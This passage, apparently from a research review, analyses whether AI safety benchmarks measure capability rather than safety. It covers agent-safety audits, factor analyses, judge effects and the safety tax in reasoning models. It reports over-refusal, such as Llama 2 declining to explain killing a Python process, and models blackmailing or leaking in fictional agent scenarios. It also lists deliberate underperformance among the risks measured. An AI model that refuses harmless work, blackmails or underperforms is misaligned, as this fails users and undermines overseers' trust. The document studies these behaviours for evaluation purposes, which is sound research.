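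*PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports only a weak correlation between models' propensity for dangerous behaviour, in areas such as cybersecurity, and their ranking on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked near the top and had one of the highest propensities, while Claude 4 Sonnet had a much lower propensity than most models ranked above it. LMArena is a rough measure of capability, though. An earlier version had a correlation of 0.62 with the capability score in the *Safetywashing* study.

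A correlation also does not show how much a score changes. If a safety score rises from 90.0 to 90.5 to 91.0 as models become more capable, the rank correlation is 1, but few developers would advertise a one-point gain. Another reader, nostalgebraist, suggested reporting the spread of the scores as well as the correlation, and adamk agreed this was a more natural way to make the point.

### An audit of agent-safety benchmarks

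The original study covered chatbots, but developers now also test models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether each is unsafe. In AgentHarm, the model is asked to carry out harmful tasks itself. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it reads, though only five models had results on AgentDojo. Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

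They found that a program with no judgement at all could beat real models on R-Judge. The benchmark's headline metric is an F1 score, which here combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Of R-Judge's 571 records, 301 are unsafe, a share π of 52.7%. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all of them, so its recall is 1 and its precision is π. Its score is therefore

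F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 1.054 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini scored only 0.702, even though it labeled 97% of the safe records correctly. On balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, the constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

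Whether R-Judge looks like a capability test also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, MMLU had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the F1 score and 0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 with specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly clears. All three metrics use the same answers. More capable models were better at catching unsafe behaviour but hardly any better at recognising harmless behaviour, so a single label such as "entangled with capability" does not describe the whole benchmark.

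Lack of capability can raise or lower a model's safety score. AgentHarm gives credit for safety when a model attempts a harmful task and fails, so a weak model may look safer than it is. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. On R-Judge, it labeled only 4% of the harmless records as safe, so its high AgentHarm score is unlikely to reflect an ability to distinguish harmful from harmless behavior.

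*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite error. The researchers fine-tuned small models on tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, and some of the models then answered harmful requests with a single letter too. Llama Guard, a model that developers use to detect unsafe text, classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so models that fine-tuning had made incoherent appeared dangerous.

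### Trends that faded as the sample grew

Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation across 18 models between how well a model cleared harmless records on R-Judge and how well it avoided harmful tasks on AgentHarm (rank correlation +0.02). Their initial results from seven models had suggested a trade-off, with a correlation of −0.64. But when they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The 18-model result is also sensitive to which models are included. Depending on which company's models are left out, the correlation ranges from −0.22 to +0.39.

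They also tested whether models would blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among 21 models, capability had a rank correlation of −0.44 with avoiding this misbehaviour, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. Wang and colleagues then added 19 models. The correlation was +0.07 among the new models alone and −0.16 among all 40.

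The link was therefore weaker in the larger sample, but this does not prove that it has changed, because the 95% interval for the difference (−0.25 to +0.78) includes zero. The safest conclusion is that neither sample is enough to establish whether greater capability goes with more or less of this kind of misbehaviour.

Differences between developers were easier to see. Among the more capable models, the rate of avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 1% to 100%. Models from the same developer tended to resemble each other even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. This could reflect the developers' training methods or skills as an agent that MMLU and GPQA do not measure.

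### What adjusting for capability can settle

If two safety benchmarks both depend on capability, their scores will rise together even if they have nothing else in common. Partial correlation estimates how much of the link remains once capability is taken into account. For two safety scores x and y and a capability score z, it is

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) · r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)).

Suppose two safety scores correlate with each other at 0.6, and each correlates with capability at 0.7. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, between them. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement comes from capability. Wang and colleagues used a rank-based version. They predicted each model's rank on both benchmarks from its capability rank, then calculated the rank correlation between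 the two sets of errors.

The clearest correlation after the adjustment was between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, at 0.72 across 19 models (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The two tests therefore seem to measure something that MMLU and GPQA do not. Both score whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the result supports a link between two measures of that behaviour rather than a general quality of safety.

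A partial correlation near zero is harder to interpret. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success on ordinary customer-service tasks, and after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, none of the safety scores had a clear link with that success. But a study of about 18 models has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true size is about 0.62 or more, so theirs could easily have missed moderate links.

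The adjustment also removes only the capability that the chosen tests measure. Suppose two safety scores and MMLU each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and are otherwise unrelated. Each pair of them will then correlate at 0.64, and the partial correlation between the safety scores, controlling for MMLU, will be (0.64 − 0.64²)/(1 − 0.64²), or about 0.39. A researcher might take this as evidence of a separate safety quality, although capability alone explains the correlation. The risk of this mistake is greater for agents, because general knowledge is a poor measure of planning and tool use.

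Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing each model with itself. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested 10 models in 10 languages and measured how often attacks on them succeeded. Across the 100 combinations, attack success had a correlation of −0.47 with accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU, so attacks seemed to work less well where models were more capable. After the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was only −0.03, so models that were unusually weak in a particular language showed almost no tendency to be unusually easy to attack in it.

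The averages for single languages show a similar pattern. Models were only 1.5 percentage points less accurate in Spanish than in English, but attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time in Spanish and 34.5% in English. In German the models were less accurate than in Spanish, yet attacks succeeded less often, at 43.9%. General ability in a language therefore does not explain these differences. But the test items also varied by country, so the cause could be the country rather than the language. Because this method subtracts each model's average, it cannot show whether more capable models are safer overall, which most buyers would want to know.

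More fundamentally, partial correlations don't show causation. If medical knowledge makes a model's advice safer, then capability is one cause of safety, and adjusting for capability removes a real improvement in safety along with any distortion.

### Splitting a safety score into its parts

A benchmark can sometimes be designed to measure capability and safety separately. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that plan robots' actions. In one task, a robot must put down a knife while a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table achieves the goal but lets the child reach it, while a safe plan puts it in a drawer. The model is told where the child is but not which actions are dangerous. A program checks the plan against fixed rules, so the result does not depend on another model's judgment.

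Zhang and colleagues give each model three scores:

- Feasibility (F) is the share of its plans that would achieve the goal.
- Safety (S) is the share that would achieve the goal without causing danger.
- Safety intention (SI) is the share that would avoid danger, whether or not the robot could carry them out.

The program calculates SI for a plan that would not work by making each action possible and then checking whether it would have caused harm. Across 23 models, S was close to F × SI, and a linear fit explained 99% of the variance in S.

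That 99% is less impressive than it sounds. By definition, S equals F multiplied by the share of workable plans that are safe, so the formula holds if that share is close to SI, meaning that workable and unworkable plans are about equally likely to avoid danger. The share is automatically close to SI for a model whose plans nearly all work. For eight of the ten middling planners, only 31–41% of workable plans were safe, mostly below the 38–57% range of SI among open-source models, so the formula slightly overstates the safety of such models.

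Even so, scoring feasibility and safety intention separately shows how much of a gain in safety comes from better planning. Zhang and colleagues compared 18 open-source models with between 3 billion and 671 billion parameters. For each tenfold increase in size, feasibility rose by 26.8 percentage points and safety by 12.0, but safety intention by only 4.5. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, feasibility rose from 0.5% to 52.5% and safety intention from 41.4% to 52.0%. The formula predicts that safety rose from 0.2% to 27.3%. If safety intention had stayed at 41.4%, predicted safety would still have reached 21.7%, so better planning alone accounts for about four fifths of the predicted gain. A developer could therefore truthfully report a large improvement in safety even if its models had become only slightly better at noticing danger.

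Planning and awareness of danger also suffered on different kinds of tasks. Long plans mainly reduced feasibility. When the safe plan needed extra steps, tasks were no harder to complete, but models were much more likely to overlook the danger. This is better evidence than the 99% figure that the two abilities are separate.

Among the best planners, nearly all failures were safety failures. Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a workable plan in only 0.4% of tasks but produced a dangerous one in about 28%. GPT-5 at its high setting and a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 both planned almost perfectly, yet they scored 81.4% and 56.7% on safety intention. Only GPT-5 and two Gemini models, all proprietary and all reasoning at length before answering, scored above 70%. Neither proprietary training nor long reasoning was enough by itself, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-source reasoning models scored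 below 57%. Three models are too few to show why they scored higher.

Safety intention is also an imperfect measure. The program skips actions that do not exist in the task, so a plan consisting only of such actions would count as avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 plans by hand and agreed with the program every time, which suggests such cases are rare. The tasks also describe the world in symbols, whereas a real robot would first have to see the child.

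### Qualities that depend on capability and still matter

A safety score may measure something important even if it depends almost entirely on capability. The *Safetywashing* study defines safety research as a set of goals that are empirically separable from general progress in capability, while Yu and colleagues define it as preventing or reducing harm from AI systems by any means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that researchers often accept a broad definition in principle but narrow it in practice, for instance by treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. Work that reduces harm in other ways then seems to fall outside the field.

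On the broader definition, a chatbot that learns the right dose of a drug becomes safer because fewer patients will take the wrong dose, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a larger model.

WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers, and a model gets a higher safety score for knowing less. *Safetywashing* found correlations with capability between −0.81 and −0.88 for WMDP's three parts, which makes it at least as closely tied to capability as ETHICS or TruthfulQA. Ren and colleagues still consider it useful, because a developer can't improve the score simply by making a model more capable. They therefore object to strong *positive* correlations, and their objection is more about who deserves credit for an improvement than about whether the quality being measured matters.

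The model that deserves the most credit for safety, given its capability, may not be the safest model. Suppose that across many models the safety score is, on average, 20 plus half the capability score. Subtracting the safety score this formula predicts from a model's actual safety score gives its capability-adjusted safety score.

| | Capability | Safety | Predicted safety | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
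| Model E | 80 | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| Model F | 40 | 48 | 40 | +8 |

A foundation looking for promising safety methods should study model F, which is safer than its capability predicts. A hospital should prefer model E if the benchmark reflects the harms it cares about, since E is the safer of the two. Adding other models to the comparison would also change the adjusted scores, even though E and F would behave as before. A developer that publishes an adjusted score should therefore publish the original score with it.

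adamk and colleagues draw a further conclusion about research. If a safety problem shrinks as models become more capable, they argue, safety researchers should leave it to others and work on problems that will persist. This is reasonable advice for dividing up a limited budget, but a high correlation does not show that a problem will shrink far enough or soon enough. Suppose four successive models give dangerous medical advice in 20%, 12%, 8% and 6% of difficult cases. The correlation with capability is perfect, and the last model is still too dangerous to use without supervision. A high correlation may also mean only that the benchmark fails to capture the problem, as adamk and colleagues acknowledge.

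They limit their argument to benchmarks whose scores researchers try to raise, and set aside "diagnostic" ones, which check whether a model has reached a threshold. A hospital that tests a model before using it is making a diagnostic check. It should count every dangerous answer, whether the model lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it, and look into the cause when deciding how to fix the problem.

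## Whether the parts of safety go together

A model can refuse every request for a bomb recipe and still repeat false medical claims. If models that failed in one of these ways usually failed in the other, an evaluator could test for one and infer the other, and safety would be a single dimension, roughly as capability is. If not, a good score on one safety benchmark is little evidence of a good score on another.

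Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the largest test so far of whether the parts of safety go together. They collected responses from up to 192 chat models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. For each benchmark, they used the item response formula to estimate every model's ability, which here means its tendency to respond in the way the benchmark rewards. They then ran a factor analysis on the abilities of the 134 models that had a valid score on every retained item.

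### Three factors in eight benchmarks

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was only 0.10, compared with 0.675 for the capability benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* study. A single factor can still explain nearly half the variance because it can load positively on some benchmarks and negatively on others, and some safety benchmarks do reward opposite behaviour.

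| Benchmark | What it is supposed to test | Who or what scores it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
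| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Harm that depends on context, in health questions | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.89, so the two benchmarks are close to interchangeable. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. For example, when a user asked how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), Llama 2 replied that it could not explain how to harm a living being. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both correlate negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless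 ones more often. *PowerBench* (2026) reports that the papers introducing XSTest, another over-refusal benchmark, and OR-Bench found the same tendency. A high HarmBench score therefore doesn't show whether a model recognises danger or refuses anything suspicious.

The truthfulness factor has a correlation of 0.01 with refusal strictness, so knowing how strict a model is barely helps predict its score on the truthfulness factor. Individual benchmarks can still be related. Models that did well on AHB tended to do badly on TruthfulQA, with a correlation of −0.56.

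Two of the factors contain benchmarks that do not fit their labels. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should decline, but it groups with TruthfulQA rather than HarmBench. AdvBench also tests refusal, but it groups with Health-ORSC, at a correlation of 0.58. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by searching for set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how models word their refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern, not as validated qualities.

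The number of factors is also uncertain. One version of parallel analysis retained three factors and another retained two. When the researchers analysed individual items instead of whole benchmarks, adding a second dimension improved predictions of left-out models' responses about twice as much as adding a third. They conclude that the only robust finding is "at least two" factors. Two of their three factors rest on just two benchmarks each, so adding or removing a benchmark could easily change them.

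### A conflicting result on over-refusal

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often 21 open models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. They conclude that the two failures are independent. If models differed mainly in strictness, the correlation should be clearly negative, because stricter models would refuse more requests of both kinds, harmless and harmful.

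Much of the disagreement comes from Airavata, a small model for Hindi. It refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, while no other model refused more than 11.2%. It also complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published OR-Bench results is about −0.38. That is still much weaker than in the larger study, perhaps because these harmful requests were easier to recognise. Five of the models complied with none of them, so we cannot tell from them which of the five was strictest.

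Even if models that refuse more harmful requests generally refuse more harmless ones too, a model can reject nearly all harmful requests and still accept nearly all harmless ones. Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 0.2% of the harmful requests and refused 0.8% of the harmless ones.

### How scoring changes the result

A judge, usually another language model, decides whether a response is harmful, and judges apply different standards. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated the effect of the scoring method from that of the prompts. They used five benchmarks based on AI companies' usage policies and scored 13 open models' responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring methods, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scoring method for each model. Each model answered each prompt only once, so differences between scoring methods could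 not come from differences in its answers.

ForbiddenQuestions, one of the five, rated about 97% of the responses to its own prompts as unsafe. The figure was about 45% with StrongREJECT's scoring and about 12% with JailbreakBench's. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas JailbreakBench requires specific harmful details.

A different standard can also reverse a ranking, as two invented models show.

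| Per 100 harmful requests | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 60 | 20 |
| Discusses the subject without usable detail | 0 | 70 |
| Gives usable detail | 40 | 10 |
| Unsafe rate if any answer counts | 40% | 80% |
| Unsafe rate if only usable detail counts | 40% | 10% |

Khan and Hadfield-Menell found the most disagreement on borderline responses like those in the second row, such as an explanation of how someone could misuse surveillance cameras. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points against 9.9). This held for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small. Each scoring method in their experiment combines a judge, its instructions and a threshold, so the results do not show which of these matters most.

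The most and least safe models kept similar ranks under nearly every combination. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models modified to stop them refusing were always among the four least safe. But one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. A buyer is more likely to choose between models in the middle, where the ranking is least reliable.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed closely on rates of over-refusal (a correlation of 0.99) but much less on rates of harmful compliance (0.36). Recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a partial answer with a warning is harmful. Low agreement about harm would weaken the correlation between any two harm benchmarks that use different judges, even if the underlying behaviour were the same.

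Question format also affects safety scores. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same items with and without a list of possible answers. On a sycophancy test, 33.7% of answers were safe with the list and 53.3% without it. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others. Gringras also found that detecting refusals by keywords instead of with a language model judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. This is another reason to be cautious about a factor made up of the two benchmarks that search for set phrases.

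### Whether refusal is a single quality

Refusing harmful requests might be a single dimension even if safety as a whole is not. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, most of them at four randomness settings, on harmful requests in ten languages. The first eigenvalue was 7.4 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required. On a second benchmark the ratio was only 3.3. They conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, but all their prompts asked for something harmful, and one judge scored every response. The results therefore support a single dimension of refusal but don't cover truthfulness or over-refusal.

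Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, reached a different conclusion using HELM Safety, a set of safety tests from the Stanford group that made HELM. Four of HELM Safety's five datasets test whether a model handles harmful requests safely. On three of those four, the 81 models passed between 92% and 94% of items on average, so the scores barely distinguished the models. Only the HarmBench scores, which averaged 67%, varied enough to analyse.

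The researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench results and predicted them from the rest. The best version with one dimension gave the actual outcomes a typical probability of about 72%, and a version with three dimensions gave them 77%. The three dimensions were direct requests, requests within a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

Copyright was the most distinct of the three, correlating at 0.45 and 0.60 with the others. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorised them, so a model can pass these items without refusing anything. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still predicted better than one, but only slightly (about 76% against 75%).

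These results are more compatible than they seem, because one dimension can dominate while a second still improves predictions. Stewart and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.785 between refusing direct requests and refusing those within a scenario. For two equally important abilities with that correlation, the eigenvalues are 1 + 0.785 and 1 − 0.785, a ratio of 8.3. That ratio would easily pass the multilingual study's test, although the two abilities are not identical.

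The answer also depends on the type of harm. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared the models' rankings across different benchmarks for the same category of harm, and across different categories within one benchmark.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
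| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The choice of benchmark made little difference for fraud, but a model's rank on privacy depended more on who had built the test than on the category. Two companies that both report "privacy" scores may therefore be measuring different things. The high figures in the last column are consistent with models having a general tendency to refuse, but scoring the tests with the same judge would also raise them.

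### Scores on more varied risks

The parts of safety seem to go together least when a study covers very different behaviours. Gringras tested models on social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy, both directly and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. The study estimates a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variation in models' average scores that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same kind. Leaving the scaffolds aside, it is roughly

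coefficient = V / (V + W/n),

where V is the variance in how safe models are in general, W is the variance from models being unusually safe or unsafe on particular benchmarks, and n is the number of benchmarks. Gringras's estimate for four benchmarks is 0.25, which implies that W is about 12 times V. With 12 benchmarks, the formula gives 0.5.

This estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only five models. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, and leaving out the sycophancy test raises the estimate to 0.58. Khan and Hadfield-Menell describe Gringras's result as near-zero generalizability, but the results in the October 2026 version are also consistent with a high value. They show only that nobody should assume an average over these four tests would hold on others.

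In *DeepSight*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on nine "frontier" risks, including manipulation, deception and deliberate underperformance. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest average score but tied for the lowest on manipulation, at 1.1%. The researchers report that no model came first on more than two of the nine risks, but this is true only if ties are excluded. GPT-4o came first or tied for first on four.

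The number of first places is weak evidence because small differences at the top can decide it. A better check is how much the models' averages differ. If nine scores are unrelated, the variance of their average is the sum of their variances divided by 81. For the published scores, that gives a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, while the actual standard deviation is 4.0. The nine scores therefore rise and fall together only a little. However, two of them averaged 95% or more and could barely distinguish the models.

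### Why the studies differ

None of these studies supports treating refusal, truthfulness, bias and honesty as a single dimension. Their results differ mainly on narrower questions, and much of that difference comes from how the studies were designed.

| Study | Models | Behaviour tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Patel and colleagues | 16, at several settings | Refusal, in ten languages | One main dimension |
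| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | Responses to harmful requests, including copyright | More than one dimension |
| Khan and Hadfield-Menell | 13 | Compliance with harmful requests | Agreement depends on the type of harm |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134 | Refusal, over-refusal and truthfulness | At least two dimensions |
| Gringras | 5 | Bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy | Too imprecise to tell |
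| Zhang, Guo and colleagues | 14 | Nine frontier risks | Scores only slightly related |

The choice of benchmarks probably matters most, because a factor analysis can only find dimensions that its benchmarks reflect. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no benchmark for bias or sycophancy, so their three factors can't be a complete list of the parts of safety.

The choice of models can strengthen or weaken correlations between safety measures. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three models modified to stop refusing, which raises correlations between harm benchmarks because these models score near the bottom on nearly all of them. Including Airavata weakened the link between over-refusal and harmful compliance. TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, so the truthfulness factor may partly reflect capability.

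### What "safer" can mean

One model is most clearly safer than another when it does better on every behaviour tested. In Al Hasan and Biswas's results, Qwen-2.5-7B refused fewer harmless requests than Airavata and complied with fewer harmful ones on both OR-Bench and XSTest. Qwen is therefore preferable on these tests whichever failure is considered worse, but the tests do not measure truthfulness.

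Most safety comparisons are harder because one model can do better on one measure and worse on another. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and refused 11.1% of harmless ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B complied with 29.7% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones. Llama is safer if safety means only rarely helping with harm. An evaluator for a health service might disagree, because a patient who is refused information about the signs of an overdose could also come to harm.

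Anyone claiming that a model is safer should therefore name the behaviour, the prompts and the scoring method. The claimed difference should also be larger than what a change of judge could produce. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges to score Llama-3.1-8B on ToxiGen, a test of hate speech, and got harmful compliance rates of 0.11% and 1.12%. A gap of one percentage point between two models on that test could come entirely from the judges if a different judge had scored each model.

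## Whether improving one dimension worsens another

Making a model stricter about harmful requests may also make it refuse more harmless ones. Experiments that change a model and measure several qualities have found that improving one can worsen another by a lot or a little, and that sometimes both improve. Because the results vary, the useful question is what causes one quality to worsen when another improves.

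### The Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier is the set of results at which nobody can improve one quality without worsening another. Suppose a model gives every request a risk estimate and refuses when the estimate is above a threshold. The estimates for harmless requests follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The estimates for harmful requests have the same spread but are d points higher on average. With a threshold of t, the model refuses

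Φ(d − t) of the harmful requests and Φ(−t) of the harmless ones,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Gap (d) | Threshold (t) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| 2 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

With a gap of 2, lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so changing the threshold only moves the model along one frontier. If the developer trains the model to distinguish the two kinds of request better and the gap grows to 3, the whole frontier moves. The model can then refuse 93% of harmful requests and only 7% of harmless ones.

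Anyone who knows both refusal rates can estimate the gap by running the formula backwards:

d = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless refused).

If safety training raises both refusal rates and leaves d unchanged, it has only moved the threshold. The estimate of d is rough because real risk estimates may not follow a bell curve.

### How safety training causes over-refusal

Developers usually teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model also learns to refuse in response to harmless words in those requests. One of their examples, a request for help with a fake testimonial video, contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", either of which may later trigger a refusal.

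To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 modified to stop it refusing rejected 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on harmful requests alone, it rejected all of them. When the training also gave heavy weight to harmless examples with helpful answers, it still rejected 71.4%, but this fell to 45.4% when the researchers reworded the requests to be much less like the originals. Over-refusal therefore depends partly on how closely a request resembles the harmful training data.

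Xue and colleagues then paired the cleaned-up requests with helpful answers to make training examples, and compared these with Alpaca, a general set of instructions. The table shows their average results over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

| Version of Llama 3 | Harmless requests refused | School maths questions refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
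| Before safety training | 6.5% | 0% | 83.4% |
| Trained with about 22,000 Alpaca examples | 89.6% | 95.8% | 0.5% |
| Trained with 248 matched examples | 28.5% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The formula gives gaps of about 0.5, 1.4 and 2.3 for the three versions, so the matched examples seem to have made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as less strict. The model still refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for keywords, which can miscount them, but miscounting is unlikely to explain a fall from 95.8% to 1.0% on school maths.

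### The safety tax on reasoning

The safety tax is the capability that a model loses when its developer trains it to be safer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They started with s1.1-32B, an ordinary Qwen model that other researchers had trained to reason at length. They then trained it on 1,000 harmful requests paired with one of two kinds of response. The DirectRefusal responses contain a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal, while the SafeChain responses contain long reasoning.

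| Version | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful requests given harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal training | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain training | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training the model to reason made it much less safe, and later training it to refuse made its reasoning worse. DirectRefusal training nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model weaker at reasoning than the original Qwen model. SafeChain training halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by 7 points.

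The size of the trade-off varies widely in Huang and colleagues' results, although they conclude that it seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. They tested reasoning models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. s1.1-32B lost 23 points after DirectRefusal training, while DeepSeek32B lost only 1 point after SafeChain training. LIMO32B lost 8 points after SafeChain training, yet its rate of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Because LIMO32B lost ability without becoming safer, its result is a failure of the training rather than a trade-off.

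Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, attribute the safety tax to unfamiliar wording in the training examples. Other models or people usually write the safety examples, so a model trained on them also learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning. The researchers had the model restate each example's reasoning and refusal in its own words. They kept the original wording when the restatement was too long or only commented on the task.

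They tried this on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' main model. Its average on four reasoning tests was 57.8% before safety training, 18.5% after training on the original DirectRefusal examples, and 48.7% after training on the restated ones. Both sets taught it to refuse the same requests, so about three quarters of the loss with the original examples came from their wording. The restated examples made the model slightly less safe than the original ones did. Its average on three safety tests rose from 38.3% before training to 99.5% with the original examples and 96.3% with the restated ones. Most of that difference came from disguised harmful requests, where the scores were 98.8% and 91.2%.

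### A fix that moves the cost elsewhere

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, change the training step instead. During training, a gradient tells the developer's software how to adjust each of the model's parameters to improve some goal. The researchers calculate one gradient for safety and another for reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that would make reasoning worse:

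new safety gradient = s − (min(0, s·r) / |r|²) r,

where s is the safety gradient, r is the reasoning gradient, and s·r is negative when they conflict. Imagine a model with only two parameters. The safety gradient is (3, −1) and the reasoning gradient is (0, 1), so s·r is −1. The formula turns the safety gradient into (3, 0), which keeps the change to the first parameter and drops the harmful change to the second.

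On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while average general ability barely changed, from 65.5% to 64.8%. Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. But within the general-ability average, the score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. The formula explains only part of the success, because mixing reasoning problems into the safety training also helped. Without the formula, the model scored 2.5 points lower on a maths test and 1.2 points lower on the coding test.

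A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful if it refuses to use that ability. Sun and colleagues also measured refusals. The last column gives the gap, calculated by applying the formula to their averages and counting every safe response to a harmful request as a refusal.

| Safety training | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
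| None | 51.7% | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| SafeChain | 59.3% | 2.0% | 2.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97.1% | 64.7% | 1.5 |
| STAR-1 | 94.3% | 35.0% | 2.0 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 99.0% | 47.7% | 2.4 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 96.1% | 22.3% | 2.5 |

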